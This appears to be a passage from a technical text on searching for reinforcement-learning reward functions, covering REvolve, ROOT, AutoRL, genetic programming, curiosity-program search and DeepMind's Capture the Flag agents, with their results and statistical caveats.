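REvolve uses human judgement as the fitness. In each of seven generations, GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions by altering earlier ones or combining two of them, and an agent trains on each. Ten people then each watch 20 pairs of clips, 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the better clip in each pair. The Elo rating system from chess converts the votes, 1,400 across all generations, into one score per agent. Raters also tick boxes for what they liked and what needs work, and GPT-4 receives this feedback when it revises a reward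 function.

Voting takes much less time than training. Watching every clip takes at most 31 hours, while the driving search used about 5,600 GPU hours. Because the searches need so much computation, Hazra and colleagues ran each one with only two random seeds.

To compare the final agents they recruited new raters, who had not taken part in the search. They also ran REvolve and Eureka both with human votes and with the written formulas described earlier:

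| Source of the reward | Driving | Humanoid running | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver (no reward) | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve, human votes | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, formula | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human votes | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, formula | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Human expert | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

Human votes worked better than the formula for both search methods on all three tasks. Within REvolve the gap is 46 to 72 Elo points, which means winning about 57% to 60% of comparisons. Some of this modest advantage may come from the written comments, which the formula versions did not have. The agents trained with human votes also scored higher on the formulas, so following the raters' preferences did not reduce performance on the measurable task.

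Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, replace the human raters during the search with a model that can interpret video. The user describes a behaviour in words, for example that a four-legged robot should crawl sideways like a crab with its body low. The system then repeats these steps:

1. A language model proposes which earlier reward to revise and how. Another criticises the proposal, and a third settles on a plan.
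2. A language model writes the new reward program, and a new agent trains on it from scratch.
3. The video model watches the trained agent from several angles and describes how its movement differs from the request.
4. The system stores the program, the agent, the measurements and the description in a tree, as a branch of the reward that it revised.

The tree lets the search return to an earlier, partly successful reward when later changes make things worse. The fitness here is a written description rather than a number. At the end, a language model compares the descriptions and picks the agent that best matches the request.

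Sadikoglu and colleagues tested ROOT against five other methods that use language models, on seven tasks with four simulated robots. Three video models that had no part in the search rated how well each result matched the request. ROOT averaged 4.14 out of 5, and the best of the other methods averaged 3.56. On the three tasks with human raters, people preferred ROOT's result in between 51%, which is nearly an even split, and 63% of the comparisons in which they had a preference.

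The measures often disagree. For the crab crawl, Sadikoglu and colleagues also measured whether the correct feet touched the ground together. ROOT scored 48% on this and a rival method scored 65%, but human raters still favoured ROOT over the pooled rivals. For a trot, the video models gave one method 3.94 out of 5 even though it scored zero on a measure combining survival, speed, foot coordination and smoothness. A video model can therefore give a high score to a gait that is plainly wrong, and a search that relies on one may select for movement that only looks right.

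The stored history contributed more than the video descriptions. On three of the tasks, removing the history lowered the average rating from 3.98 to 2.80, and removing the video feedback as well lowered it to 1.84. Sadikoglu and colleagues did not test a version with the history but without the video, so we don't know how much the video feedback adds to the full system.

### Luck in the winning score

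Whatever the fitness, the search measures it with error and then picks the reward function with the highest score. That score therefore overestimates the reward function's true fitness on average, even if each measurement is unbiased.

Suppose a search tries 80 reward functions, as one run of Eureka does, and that all of them are equally good, with a true success rate of 0.60. Suppose also that each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Testing an agent on 100 episodes is enough to cause an error of about this size, before counting any luck in training. The largest of 80 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.43 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will be around

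$$0.60 + 2.43 \times 0.05 \approx 0.72.$$

The search appears to have found an improvement of 0.12, but the true improvement is zero. This false improvement grows slowly as the search tries more candidates, reaching about 0.15 with 400.

To correct the score, the designer trains new agents on the winning reward with fresh random seeds and ignores the original measurement. The reward won partly because its first error was large and positive. The new errors are independent of the first, so their expected value is zero and the expected score falls back to 0.60. With five new agents, the standard error of their average score is $0.05/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.022$.

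In a real search some rewards are better than others, so only part of the winner's lead disappears on retraining. If the true success rates also vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, the winner will appear about 0.17 better than the average candidate, and half of that lead will be real. Retraining gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's success rate, but a better reward may still have lost by chance. The designer can reduce that risk by retraining the top five or ten candidates and choosing among them. Because this choice also relies on noisy scores, the final estimate needs another new set of seeds.

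Training and testing both need fresh seeds. Sadikoglu and colleagues report results over three seeds, but they only reran the same trained agent with each one. Their results show how much that agent's performance varies between test episodes, but not how well another agent trained on the same reward would perform, or whether a second search would find an equally good reward.

Systems that select continuously cannot stop to retrain every candidate, so they average over time. Wang and colleagues updated fitness after each match by

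$$F^{n} = 0.999\,F^{n-1} + 0.001\,R^{n},$$

where $R^n$ is the latest score. A match loses half its influence only after about 690 more matches, which removes most of the noise. But the agents keep learning during that time, so the average partly reflects how they used to play. Wang and colleagues also waited four million steps before letting evolution act on a candidate, to give its score time to become meaningful.

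## Choosing which reward functions the search can reach

An outer loop can find a reward function only if the format the designer chose can express it. The designer may let the search set a few numbers, fill gaps in a formula, or write a whole program.

### One task in five forms

Suppose a wheeled robot must drive to a goal without hitting anything, and its fitness is the share of test runs in which it reaches the goal. At each step the simulator supplies the distance to the goal, $d$, and the distance to the nearest obstacle, $c$, both in metres.

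The simplest form of reward function is a table of weights on events. For a robot travelling to a goal, the table might give 10 for arriving, −5 for a collision and −0.01 for every step. The table is easy to read, and the search has only three numbers to adjust. But the reward can't depend on how close the robot is to a wall, because no event in the table records that. DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents used a table of this kind with 13 game events.

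A template is a formula that a person writes with the constants left open:

$$r = -\theta_1 d + \theta_2 c - \theta_3\,[\text{collision}] + \theta_4\,[\text{arrival}],$$

where a bracket is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. This reward changes smoothly as the robot moves, and it is still easy to read. The search can drop a term by setting its constant to zero, but it can't add one. It can't discover, for instance, that clearance stops mattering beyond half a metre.

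A search over expression trees builds the formula itself. The leaves of a tree are variables and constants, and each branching point applies an operation to the branches below it. The reward $r = \min(c, 0.5) - d$ has subtraction at the top, with the minimum of $c$ and 0.5 on one side and $d$ on the other. Clearance beyond half a metre adds nothing to this reward. A person can read a tree this small, but evolved trees are often messier.

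A neural network can compute the reward as

$$r = \mathbf{v}^{\top}\sigma\big(\mathbf{W}^{\top}(d, c) + \mathbf{b}\big),$$

the same form that Wang and colleagues evolved for their social dilemmas. With eight hidden units it has 32 adjustable numbers, and with enough units it can approximate any continuous function of $d$ and $c$. A small change to the numbers usually changes the reward only slightly, which suits gradient methods. But a person learns almost nothing from reading the numbers, and a network built for two inputs can't accept a third.

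The last form is program code:

```python
def reward(d, d_previous, c, collision, arrived):
    if arrived:
        return 10.0
    if collision:
        return -5.0
    progress = d_previous - d
    too_close = max(0.0, 0.5 - c)
    return progress - 2.0 * too_close
```

A reward function written as a program can express everything the other forms can, and it can also store earlier observations or train its own neural network. People can read clearly written code, but a random edit to it often produces code that doesn't run. *Eureka* and its successors have a language model write the edits instead.

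### Genetic programming

Before language models could do this, researchers searched over expressions with genetic programming, which applies selection, copying and mutation to formulas or programs. Mutation replaces a random branch of a tree with a new random branch, so $\min(c, 0.5) - d$ might become $c \times c - d$. Crossover swaps branches between two parents. Swapping the $d$ in $\min(c, 0.5) - d$ with the $1 + d$ in $10/(1+d)$ produces the children $\min(c, 0.5) - (1 + d)$ and $10/d$. The second child grows without limit as the robot nears the goal, so one swap can turn a reasonable reward into a very different one.

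Singh and colleagues found their rewards by trying every candidate on a coarse grid of values. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, applied genetic programming to their grid world of food and water. The search used PushGP, which evolves programs in the Push language. Each Push instruction takes its inputs from a stack of values and puts its result back on a stack. An instruction that finds too few inputs does nothing, so any program spliced together from two others still runs.

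The evolved reward that used only the agent's hunger and thirst beat the best one from the exhaustive search, because evolution could choose values between the grid points. Niekum then added the agent's position as two more inputs. The larger search lagged behind the smaller one until about the tenth generation, and then found a slightly better reward. Position may help because food and water are always in corners. Adding two or four inputs of random noise slowed the search only a little.

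In the fuller study, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010), the agent received the evolved expression in addition to its usual reward. This helped slightly in a fixed environment and more when the environment changed or the agent's life was short. These results fit the explanation that a separate reward makes up for an agent's limits.

To show that evolution produced a gain over the plain reward, an experiment must also test randomly generated expressions. Gulčíková (2025) did this in *Evolutionary Algorithms in Reinforcement Learning*, using a sparse-reward version of CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Agents learned up to 15 times faster with evolved shaping than without shaping. But random expressions also helped, and evolved ones beat them mainly with one of the two learning algorithms, PPO, which learns only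 from the current policy's experience. When the original reward is very sparse, many kinds of extra signal may be enough to get learning started.

*Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues, 2020) used expression trees for harder tasks, such as making simulated bodies run. Its population of 50 included both agents that learned from evolved rewards and policies that evolved directly, and all of them shared their experience. This mixture beat purely evolved policies on three of four bodies, so the evolved rewards seem to have helped. Agents with evolved rewards alone did poorly on these bodies, although they reached the maximum score in two simple video games.

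One of the evolved rewards, for a helicopter game, has 22 operations, while the neural curiosity reward that Sheikh and colleagues used for comparison has 5,634 parameters. They say the evolved reward is easier to analyse but don't claim that it is interpretable. Some of its operations have no effect. For example, it adds zero to its final result, and it compares the cosine of zero, which is 1, with a number that is already at least 1. Selection doesn't remove such operations unless the fitness measure penalises them.

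### AutoRL: filling in a template

At Google, Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, searched a much narrower space. They wrote the terms of the reward themselves and left the constants to the search. A simulated robot with a laser scanner learned either to drive to a point or to follow a path marked by waypoints. Fitness was whether it reached the point, or the share of waypoints it reached. The search chose these weights:

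| Term | Driving to a point | Following a path |
|---|---|---|
| Each step | −0.446 | −0.035 |
| Each metre from the goal or next waypoint | −0.333 | −0.910 |
| Collision | −0.120 | −34.158 |
| Turning, per radian per second | −0.153 | – |
| Clearance | +0.671 per metre | −4.769 within 0.53 m of an obstacle |
| Reaching the goal | +16.081 | – |

The collision penalties differ by a factor of almost 300, and in the first task the penalty for a collision is smaller than the penalty for a single step. Few designers would have tried that. The reward for clearance may be much of what keeps the robot away from walls. The weights are also just the best of 1,000 trials, so quite different ones might do equally well.

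Each trial trained a new agent for five million steps, which took about 12 hours, and 100 trials ran at once. The first 100 used random weights. An evolutionary optimiser then proposed new weights based on the finished trials. A second search kept the best reward fixed and varied the sizes of the agent's neural networks. Chiang and colleagues ran the two searches separately because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of settings. They gave 12 days as the time for training 1,000 agents.

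In the training environment, the AutoRL agent for driving to a point scored 0.90, and the hand-tuned one scored 0.54. For following a path, the scores were 0.56 and 0.26. The gap was much smaller in three unfamiliar office buildings, where the AutoRL agent succeeded 89% of the time at driving to a point, against 86.5% for the hand-tuned one, and 98.7% against 88.3% at following a path. (The gains of 26% and 23% in the paper's abstract are over other methods, such as conventional planners.) The hand-tuned robots often twirled, alternating between forward and reverse, although their scanners couldn't see behind them. Since AutoRL also tuned the networks, these figures don't isolate the effect of the reward.

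The choice of template also mattered. The path-following agents learned good behaviour only after Chiang and colleagues let the search adjust the spacing between waypoints and how close the robot had to come to each one.

*Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) made a fairer comparison between tuning the reward and tuning learning settings such as the learning rate and discount factor, with a budget of up to 1,000 agents for each search. In three of the tasks, an ant, a two-legged walker and a humanoid had to travel; in the fourth, a humanoid had to stand up. Each reward template reused the terms of the task's standard reward: progress, a penalty for effort, a bonus for staying alive and, except for the walker, a penalty for impacts.

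With soft actor-critic (SAC), a learning algorithm that reuses old experience, tuning the reward gave the best results on all four tasks. The gains were small on the simpler tasks, but the travelling humanoid's distance improved by 489%. With PPO, tuning the reward gave the best results only for the walker and the travelling humanoid. The best weights also depended on the algorithm. For the travelling humanoid, the weight on progress was 0.91 with SAC and 0.19 with PPO, while the weight on impacts was 0.34 with SAC and 0.84 with PPO.

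Faust and colleagues also repeated the searches using the total standard reward as fitness. On the task where a humanoid had to stand up, this produced an agent that kept jumping up and falling down. With height as fitness, the agent rose steadily to just above a kneeling position and stopped there. A stricter fitness that counted only standing at 1.4 metres would have given the search little to select on, because few agents got that high. Many levelled off at 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres and would all have scored zero.

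### Searching over curiosity programs

In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (2020), Alet, Schneider and colleagues searched for programs that compute a curiosity reward, which encourages an agent to explore. In their language, a program is a graph of at most seven modules. Some modules supply the current state, the action and the next state. Others store recent values, do arithmetic, or contain a neural network that keeps learning while the agent acts. The language can express several previously published curiosity methods.

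The modules adapt to the environment, so a network module takes a form suited to images when states are images, and becomes an ordinary network of the right size when they are lists of numbers. The same program can therefore run in a video game and on a simulated robot. A neural network with fixed weights can't switch between such different environments because it needs inputs of the same kind and size.

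The search took place in a small grid world, with fitness equal to the number of different cells the agent visited in its lifetime. Alet and colleagues used several cheap tests to avoid wasting training runs:

1. *Duplicates.* They fed two programs the same made-up data for tens of steps and discarded one if the outputs were identical.
2. *Pointless learning.* They discarded programs whose networks could reach a perfect score while ignoring their input, for instance by always outputting zero. About 52,000 programs survived these first two tests.
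3. *Prediction.* They predicted a program's fitness from the ten most similar programs already tried, where similar programs are those that use the same operations about equally often. The correlation with actual fitness was only 0.54, but this was enough to put many good programs early in the queue. One program in ten was a random pick, so that the search didn't neglect unusual ones.
4. *Early stopping.* They ended a training run once it fell clearly behind the best programs at the same point.

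The search covered 26,000 programs, half of the total, which were estimated to include 88% of the top 1%. It took 13 days of computing on one graphics processor, or about 44 seconds per program. About 0.5% of programs were clearly better than the rest.

The best program has five operations. It trains a network to predict the agent's action from the state that followed, so the network learns to imitate the policy. At each step, the reward is large when the network's predictions from the old and new states differ. The agent therefore gets more reward for moving between states in which it would act differently. Of the top 16 programs, 13 were variants of this one. Alet and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal like it, and suspected that it was too simple for people to expect it to work.

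An agent with a real task also needs the task's own reward, $r_t$. A second search, on a spacecraft-landing game, tried 2,500 ways of combining it with the curiosity reward, $i_t$, and chose

$$\hat r_t = \frac{(1 + i_t - t/T)\,i_t + (t/T)\,r_t}{1 + i_t},$$

where $T$ is the length of the agent's life. At the start this equals $i_t$, and at the end it is close to $r_t$ if $i_t$ is small. The agent explores first and pursues the task later, so the reward changes as the agent learns.

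The 2,000 best programs from the grid world were then tested on the landing game and acrobot. More than 90% of those with clearly good scores in the grid world also did well in each new task. The top 16 were then tested on a one-legged hopper and a four-legged ant for 500,000 steps. On the hopper they averaged between 589 and 651 points, compared with 628 to 693 for three published methods and 319 to 525 for constant or random rewards. The search had not used either body, so luck did not inflate these scores as it did the scores used to select the programs. However, each program had only two runs. The programs matched human designs on the hopper and ant, and outperformed them in the grid world and on acrobot.

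### What a larger space costs

The number of candidates in a search depends on the cost of each one as well as on the form of the reward:

| Search | What it varied | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, boxes world | Seven numbers | 54,000 |
| Chiang and colleagues | Four or six weights and a few other constants | 1,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | 14 numbers in a neural network | 50 agents at once |
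| Alet and colleagues | Programs of up to seven modules | 26,000 |
| *Eureka*, one run | Any program, written by a language model | 80 |

When each agent takes 12 hours to train, even the weights of a template are a large space to search. On a regular grid, 1,000 trials would cover between five and six values for each of four weights, but only about three values for each of six. An optimiser that learns from earlier trials does better than a grid, but extra terms still make the search harder. DeepMind ran into this problem with the many shaping terms in its simulated soccer.

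A larger space may contain a better reward, but a search with a fixed budget may not find it, as the slow start of Niekum's four-input search illustrates. A larger space also contains more rewards that exploit the fitness measure. In the robot example, a program that can read every simulator variable might reward the robot for pressing into a corner where a bug pushes it through the wall to the goal, and the fitness measure would count this as an arrival.

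Suppose one reward in 10,000 leads agents to such a bug. If candidates are independent random draws, a search that tries 1,000 has about a 10% chance of finding at least one such reward, and a search that tries 26,000 has about a 93% chance. If the search finds one, selection keeps it because its fitness is high. A small search space lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, since the humanoid that kept jumping and falling came from a search over only four weights.

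Some methods compromise between a template and free code. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) restricts the search to arithmetic combinations of human-written scoring functions, such as checks that an answer is correct or follows the required format. Free-form functions would make the space unbounded, and some of them would not run. The restricted space still includes the usual hand-made rewards. Hazra and colleagues, who allow any Python program, divide the population into separate groups, or islands, so that one early success doesn't take over the whole search. In some later systems, a language model writes the structure of the reward and a separate step tunes its constants.

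## Evolving internal rewards in Capture the Flag

The reward space for DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents was very small, with one weight for each of 13 game events, but the task was very hard. Jaderberg and colleagues named their system For The Win (FTW) because its outer loop selects agents only for winning matches. Their paper appeared as a preprint in 2018 and in *Science* in 2019. The agents beat strong human players, but they differed from the weaker baselines in more than their rewards, and the experiments only partly separate the effects of those differences.

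### The game

Training matches are two against two. A player scores by bringing the opponents' flag to their own base, but only while their own team's flag is there. A player tagged by an opponent drops any flag they are carrying and returns to their base after a delay. A player from the team that owns the dropped flag can return it by touching it, and an opponent can pick it up again.

The map changes from match to match. Indoor maps are mazes of rooms and corridors, 13 or 17 cells wide, which a program generates for each match. Outdoor maps are hilly landscapes from a set of 1,000, ten of which DeepMind reserved for testing. Each agent sees an 84 × 84 pixel view and cannot send messages to its teammate.

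Four different agents from a population of 30 play in each match. The system picks one at random and favours companions of similar skill. If the first agent would beat another with probability $p$, the chance of drawing that other agent is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(p - 0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

An agent as good as the first is therefore about seven times as likely to join the match as one that the first would beat 83% of the time. The system then assigns the four agents to teams at random. Agents learn more from evenly balanced matches because the result is uncertain.

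### The inner and outer objectives

Agent $p$ has a policy $\pi_p$, an internal reward $\mathbf{w}_p$ and a set of other training settings $\phi_p$. The two loops maximise different quantities:

$$J_{\text{inner}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{w}_p(\rho_{p,t})\right], \qquad J_{\text{outer}} = \mathbb{P}\big(\text{the team of } \pi_p \text{ wins}\big).$$

Here $\rho_{p,t}$ is the scoring event, if any, that the game registers for the agent at step $t$, and $\mathbf{w}_p$ converts it into a number. The inner and outer objectives are both averages over maps, teammates and opponents. Reinforcement learning raises the inner objective by changing the policy, and population-based training raises the outer objective by changing $\mathbf{w}_p$ and $\phi_p$. $\phi_p$ includes the learning rate and several weights in the training objective, so the outer loop tunes the learner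 as well as the reward.

Teammates share the result of a match, so the conflict between individual and group interests in Cleanup and Harvest doesn't arise within a team. But an agent's fitness depends on the rest of the population, so an agent that stops improving will win less often as the others get better.

### A reward for each of 13 events

The internal reward is a lookup table. The baselines with hand-set rewards use the points from Quake's scoreboard, while each FTW agent starts with a random scale $\varepsilon$:

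| Event | Quake points | Initial FTW weight |
|---|---|---|
| The agent captures the flag | 6 | $+\varepsilon$ |
| Its teammate captures the flag | 5 | $+\varepsilon$ |
| The agent tags an opponent who has the flag | 2 | $+\varepsilon$ |
| The agent tags an opponent without the flag | 1 | $+\varepsilon$ |
| The agent picks up the flag | 1 | $+\varepsilon$ |
| The agent returns the flag | 1 | $+\varepsilon$ |
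| Its teammate picks up the flag | 0 | $+\varepsilon$ |
| Its teammate returns the flag | 0 | $+\varepsilon$ |
| An opponent tags the agent while it has the flag | 0 | $-\varepsilon$ |
| An opponent tags the agent without the flag | 0 | $-\varepsilon$ |
| The opponents capture the flag | 0 | $-\varepsilon$ |
| The opponents pick up the flag | 0 | $-\varepsilon$ |
| The opponents return the flag | 0 | $-\varepsilon$ |

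The scale comes from a log-uniform distribution between 0.1 and 10, so it is as likely to fall between 0.1 and 1 as between 1 and 10. In the formula for the initial weights, $\varepsilon$ has no event index. If the formula is taken literally, every agent initially values a tag as highly as a capture, and the agents' initial reward tables differ only in overall size.

Even before any evolution, this table contains information that Quake points lack. Suppose an agent picks up the flag and an opponent immediately tags the agent. The agent earns 1 Quake point, although its team has gained nothing. With the initial FTW weights and $\varepsilon = 1$, the reward of 1 and the penalty of 1 cancel out, apart from a little discounting. Quake points also give an odd incentive in defence. When an opponent takes the flag, the agent earns 3 points if it tags the opponent and returns the flag, but loses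 nothing if the opponent gets away and scores.

Evolution changes a weight by 20% at a time, so a positive weight can never become negative or zero. DeepMind's researchers therefore decided in advance which events were good and which were bad, and left only the sizes of the weights to the search. In *Capture the Flag*, a later account of the work, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) write that the agents must learn "all from a single reinforcement signal per match", which is whether their team won. That describes the outer loop, but the inner loop receives far more frequent feedback from the events the researchers had already sorted into good and bad.

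### Elo ratings for teams

In the outer loop, Jaderberg and colleagues compare agents by Elo rating, which takes the strength of the other players into account. Matchmaking keeps most games fairly even, so a strong agent may win no more often than a weak one, and counting wins wouldn't reliably tell them apart.

Chess ratings apply to one player against another. To extend them to teams, Jaderberg and colleagues assume that a team's rating is the sum of its players' ratings. If $B$ and $R$ are the sums for the blue and red teams, then

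$$\mathbb{P}(\text{blue beats red}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(B - R)/400}}.$$

The system chooses the ratings that make the observed results most likely under this formula, counting a draw as half a win. To compare agents $i$ and $j$, with ratings $\psi_i$ and $\psi_j$, it computes the chance that two copies of $i$ would beat two copies of $j$. The team ratings then differ by $2(\psi_i - \psi_j)$.

Population training never includes a match between teams whose players are copies of each other, because the four players are always different agents. The fitness of a team of copies is therefore extrapolated from the results of mixed teams. If an agent plays well with others but gets in the way of its own copy, for example because both always rush for the flag and leave the base empty, a sum of individual ratings won't reflect the problem. It also can't represent a cycle in which agent A beats B, B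 beats C and C beats A.

### One evolution step

The outer loop repeats the following steps while the agents learn:

1. *Compare.* For each agent, the system periodically samples another and uses their ratings to estimate which would win as a team of copies.
2. *Copy.* If the gap is large enough, the weaker agent takes over the stronger one's policy, reward table and other settings.
3. *Perturb.* Each inherited value has a 5% chance of changing by 20%, up or down. One setting of the network, its slow time scale, is instead a fresh random whole number from 5 to 19.
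4. *Wait.* The agent plays 1,000 games before its reward and settings can change again, so that it has time to learn from the new ones.

The preprint sets the copying threshold at an estimated win probability of "less than 70%". Taken literally, this would make two equally good agents copy each other, since each has a 50% chance of winning. The rule makes more sense if the stronger agent needs at least a 70% chance, which leaves the weaker one with 30% or less. Copying would then require a gap of about 74 rating points between the two agents.

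Suppose agent A has a rating of 1,140 and agent B has 1,040. The team difference is 200 points, and A's chance of winning is $1/(1 + 10^{-0.5})$, or about 76%. B therefore copies A. With some invented values, the step might look like this:

| Setting | A | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capturing the flag | 2.40 | 1.50 | 2.40 |
| Picking up the flag | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.90 |
| Tagging an opponent without the flag | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
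| Opponents capturing the flag | −1.10 | −0.70 | −1.10 |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |

Only the weight for tagging happened to change, from 0.60 to 0.72. B now plays exactly like A, but it will learn from a reward that gives tagging slightly more weight. If this helps B's teams win, B's rating will rise and other agents will copy the new weight along with B's policy.

These changes are fairly rare. With 13 weights and a 5% chance of changing each, a copy alters 0.65 weights on average, and about 51% of copies leave the reward table unchanged. Doubling a weight takes four increases of 20%, since $1.2^4$ is about 2.07. Each agent trains for around 450,000 games, or more than four years of continuous play, so the waiting period allows at most about 450 changes of settings per agent.

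### How the rewards changed during training

Jaderberg and colleagues plot three of the 13 weights over training. Early on, the agents had a large weight for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both roughly doubled.

A plausible explanation is that a reward for picking up the flag helps most while agents are still learning where to find it. A beginner may reach the flag by chance many times before it first carries one home. Once agents capture flags reliably, the captures provide enough reward, and rewarding pickups separately may encourage agents to grab a flag when they should be defending. By then their opponents are also better at attacking, so agents more often lose by conceding captures.

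Jaderberg and colleagues also tracked how the agents' behaviour changed, using a clustering algorithm to sort two-second stretches of play into 32 groups and measuring how often each occurred. Waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear emerged early. Following a teammate became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base became more common again near the end, at about the same time as the penalty for conceding a capture increased. Human play was most similar to the agents' play at 200,000 games, less than halfway through the agents' training.

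The timing suggests that the larger penalty may have led agents to defend more, but doesn't prove it. Agents copy policies and reward weights together, so a reward weight can spread through the population just because the first agent to have it also had a good policy. Testing the penalty's effect would require holding it at its earlier value and seeing whether agents still learned to defend.

### Evolved rewards and the other improvements

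The full FTW agent also has an unusual neural network, with two recurrent parts that carry information forward in time. The fast part updates at every step, 15 times a second. The slow part updates only once every 5 to 19 steps, or roughly every third of a second to every 1.3 seconds, and predicts an internal signal that guides the agent's actions. The fast part can depart from this prediction when it receives new images, but the training objective subtracts a penalty for doing so:

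$$\mathbb{E}[R_t] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathbb{Q} \,\|\, \mathbb{P}).$$

Here $R_t$ is the discounted return from step $t$, $\mathbb{P}$ is the slow part's prediction, $\mathbb{Q}$ is the fast part's version, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two distributions differ. The penalty encourages the agent to keep to one course of action for more than one step. The network also has an external memory for storing and looking up earlier observations.

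Jaderberg and colleagues trained five kinds of agent to separate the contributions of the components. The simplest played against copies of itself, with only the result of each match as its reward. Its rating stayed near 500, about the same as an agent that acts at random. Adding Quake points to self-play produced a useful agent, but its rating peaked below that of strong human players. The full FTW agent reached almost 1,600.

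A separate test called fetch gives a finer comparison. Two copies of an agent play on an unfamiliar indoor map without opponents and capture as many flags as they can in one match. The scores are averages over 10,000 matches:

| Agent | What it adds | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play with Quake points | – | 9 |
| Population with Quake points | Varied partners, copying, and evolved settings | 14 |
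| Population with evolved rewards | An evolved reward table in place of Quake points | 23 |
| Full FTW agent | The two-timescale network | 37 |

Quake's scripted bots, which can read the whole map and game state directly, also scored 14. None of the learning agents in the table had trained on fetch. Two other agents, trained only on fetch, scored 30 with the ordinary network and 44 with the two-timescale one, so the full FTW agent came fairly close to a specialist.

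The relevant comparison for reward search is between 14 and 23 flags. Both agents use the same ordinary recurrent network, matchmaking and population-based training, which copies policies and tunes the learning rate. The improvement must therefore involve the reward, since copying good policies and tuning other settings can't explain it alone. It also isn't a direct effect of a larger reward for tagging, since there is nobody to tag in fetch.

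But the comparison doesn't show that evolution was needed to improve the reward. Quake's designers gave zero points to seven of the 13 events, while every FTW agent starts with a nonzero weight for all of them. A fixed table with sensible signs might have achieved much of the gain without any search. A control population that kept its initial random tables would have tested this, as would one with a table hand-tuned for training. The Quake points don't serve as that second control because they are a scoring system for human players.

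It is also unclear whether the gain comes from the final reward weights or from changing them during training. To find out, the researchers would have had to train new agents from scratch with the final weights, as an earlier study of population-based training did with other settings. Fetch also mainly measures navigation and coordination between teammates, whereas the outer loop selected for winning against opponents.

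The two-timescale network gives the largest step in the table, from 23 to 37, although the simpler version apparently also lacks the external memory. No agent combines the two-timescale network with Quake points, so the size of each step depends on the order in which the improvements were added. An agent that already remembers and plans well might gain either less or more from evolved rewards.

A later experiment by Stooke, Dalibard and colleagues (2020), in *Perception-Prediction-Reaction Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, provides evidence that the network matters. They kept FTW's training method, including the evolved rewards, but changed the recurrent network. Agents with an ordinary recurrent network won 50% of their matches against Quake's level-4 bots, while agents whose network had a slow and a fast part won 62%. The best version won nearly 90%, and it had an extra training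 objective that made the policies based on recent observations and on long-term memory agree with each other. All these agents had evolved rewards, so those rewards alone were evidently not enough for the strongest play.

The 30 agents copy each other's policies, so they are not independent experiments, and the variation among them doesn't show how much a second population would differ. The 10,000 matches measure only how well the finished agents play, so the size of the gain from evolved rewards is less certain than an average over that many matches might suggest.

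### Tests against human players

Forty people with experience of first-person games took part in five tournaments of eight people. Each person played two practice games against bots and then seven games in random teams of humans and agents. They didn't know which players were agents and weren't allowed to communicate. To get reliable ratings from so few games, Jaderberg and colleagues grouped the best 20% of participants as strong players and the rest as average ones.

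Synced's *DeepMind AI Reaches Human-Level Performance in Quake III Arena* (2019) rates the FTW agents at 1,600, strong humans at 1,300 and average humans at 1,050. By the team formula, two FTW agents should beat two strong humans about 97% of the time. An FTW agent paired with an average human should beat two FTW agents in about 4% of games, or about 15% if the human is strong. In the tournament, mixed teams won around 5% of their games against two FTW agents. This is close to what the formula predicts if most of the humans were average players, which gives some support to the assumption that skills add up. On average, a team of two humans captured 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two agents.

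The agents also coped with maps and team sizes they had not trained on. PCGamesN reports that agent-only teams won 74% of their tournament games as pairs and about 65% in larger teams. In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players. The ban on communication may have contributed, since people normally coordinate by talking.

Part of the agents' advantage was in accuracy and reaction time. They hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for humans, and attempted a tag 258 milliseconds after an opponent came into view, compared with 559 milliseconds for humans. Humans saw a sharper picture, had finer control and were better at long range. They made 17% of their tags from more than five map units away, compared with 0.5% for the agents.

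Jaderberg and colleagues handicapped the agents to measure how much this mattered. Against level-3 bots, reducing the agents' accuracy to 40% by discarding some of their tags lowered their win rate from 100% to 90%. Slowing their successful tags made no difference up to 375 milliseconds, but at 448 milliseconds the win rate fell to 85%. The agents had no chance to adapt to the handicaps, so they might have done better with retraining. But level-3 bots are easy opponents, and the same handicaps could lower the win rate more against good players.

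In a follow-up, Jaderberg and colleagues therefore trained new agents that received every image 267 milliseconds (four steps) late. Strong humans won 21% of their games against these agents, and intermediate players won 12%. The delayed agents and the humans made similar numbers of tags. If those games were also between two humans and two agents, a 21% win rate corresponds to a lead of around 115 rating points per agent, much less than the 300 points without a delay. Fast reactions seem to explain much of the original lead, but the agents still clearly beat humans without them.

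Two professional games testers, who could talk to each other, practised against a fixed pair of FTW agents. On one complicated map that was new to the agents, the testers learned to win consistently after six hours. They studied and mapped the agents' preferred routes, and timed their own captures to avoid them. When the map changed every game, they couldn't find a reliable strategy, and even after 12 hours of practice they won only 25% of the games and drew 6.3%.

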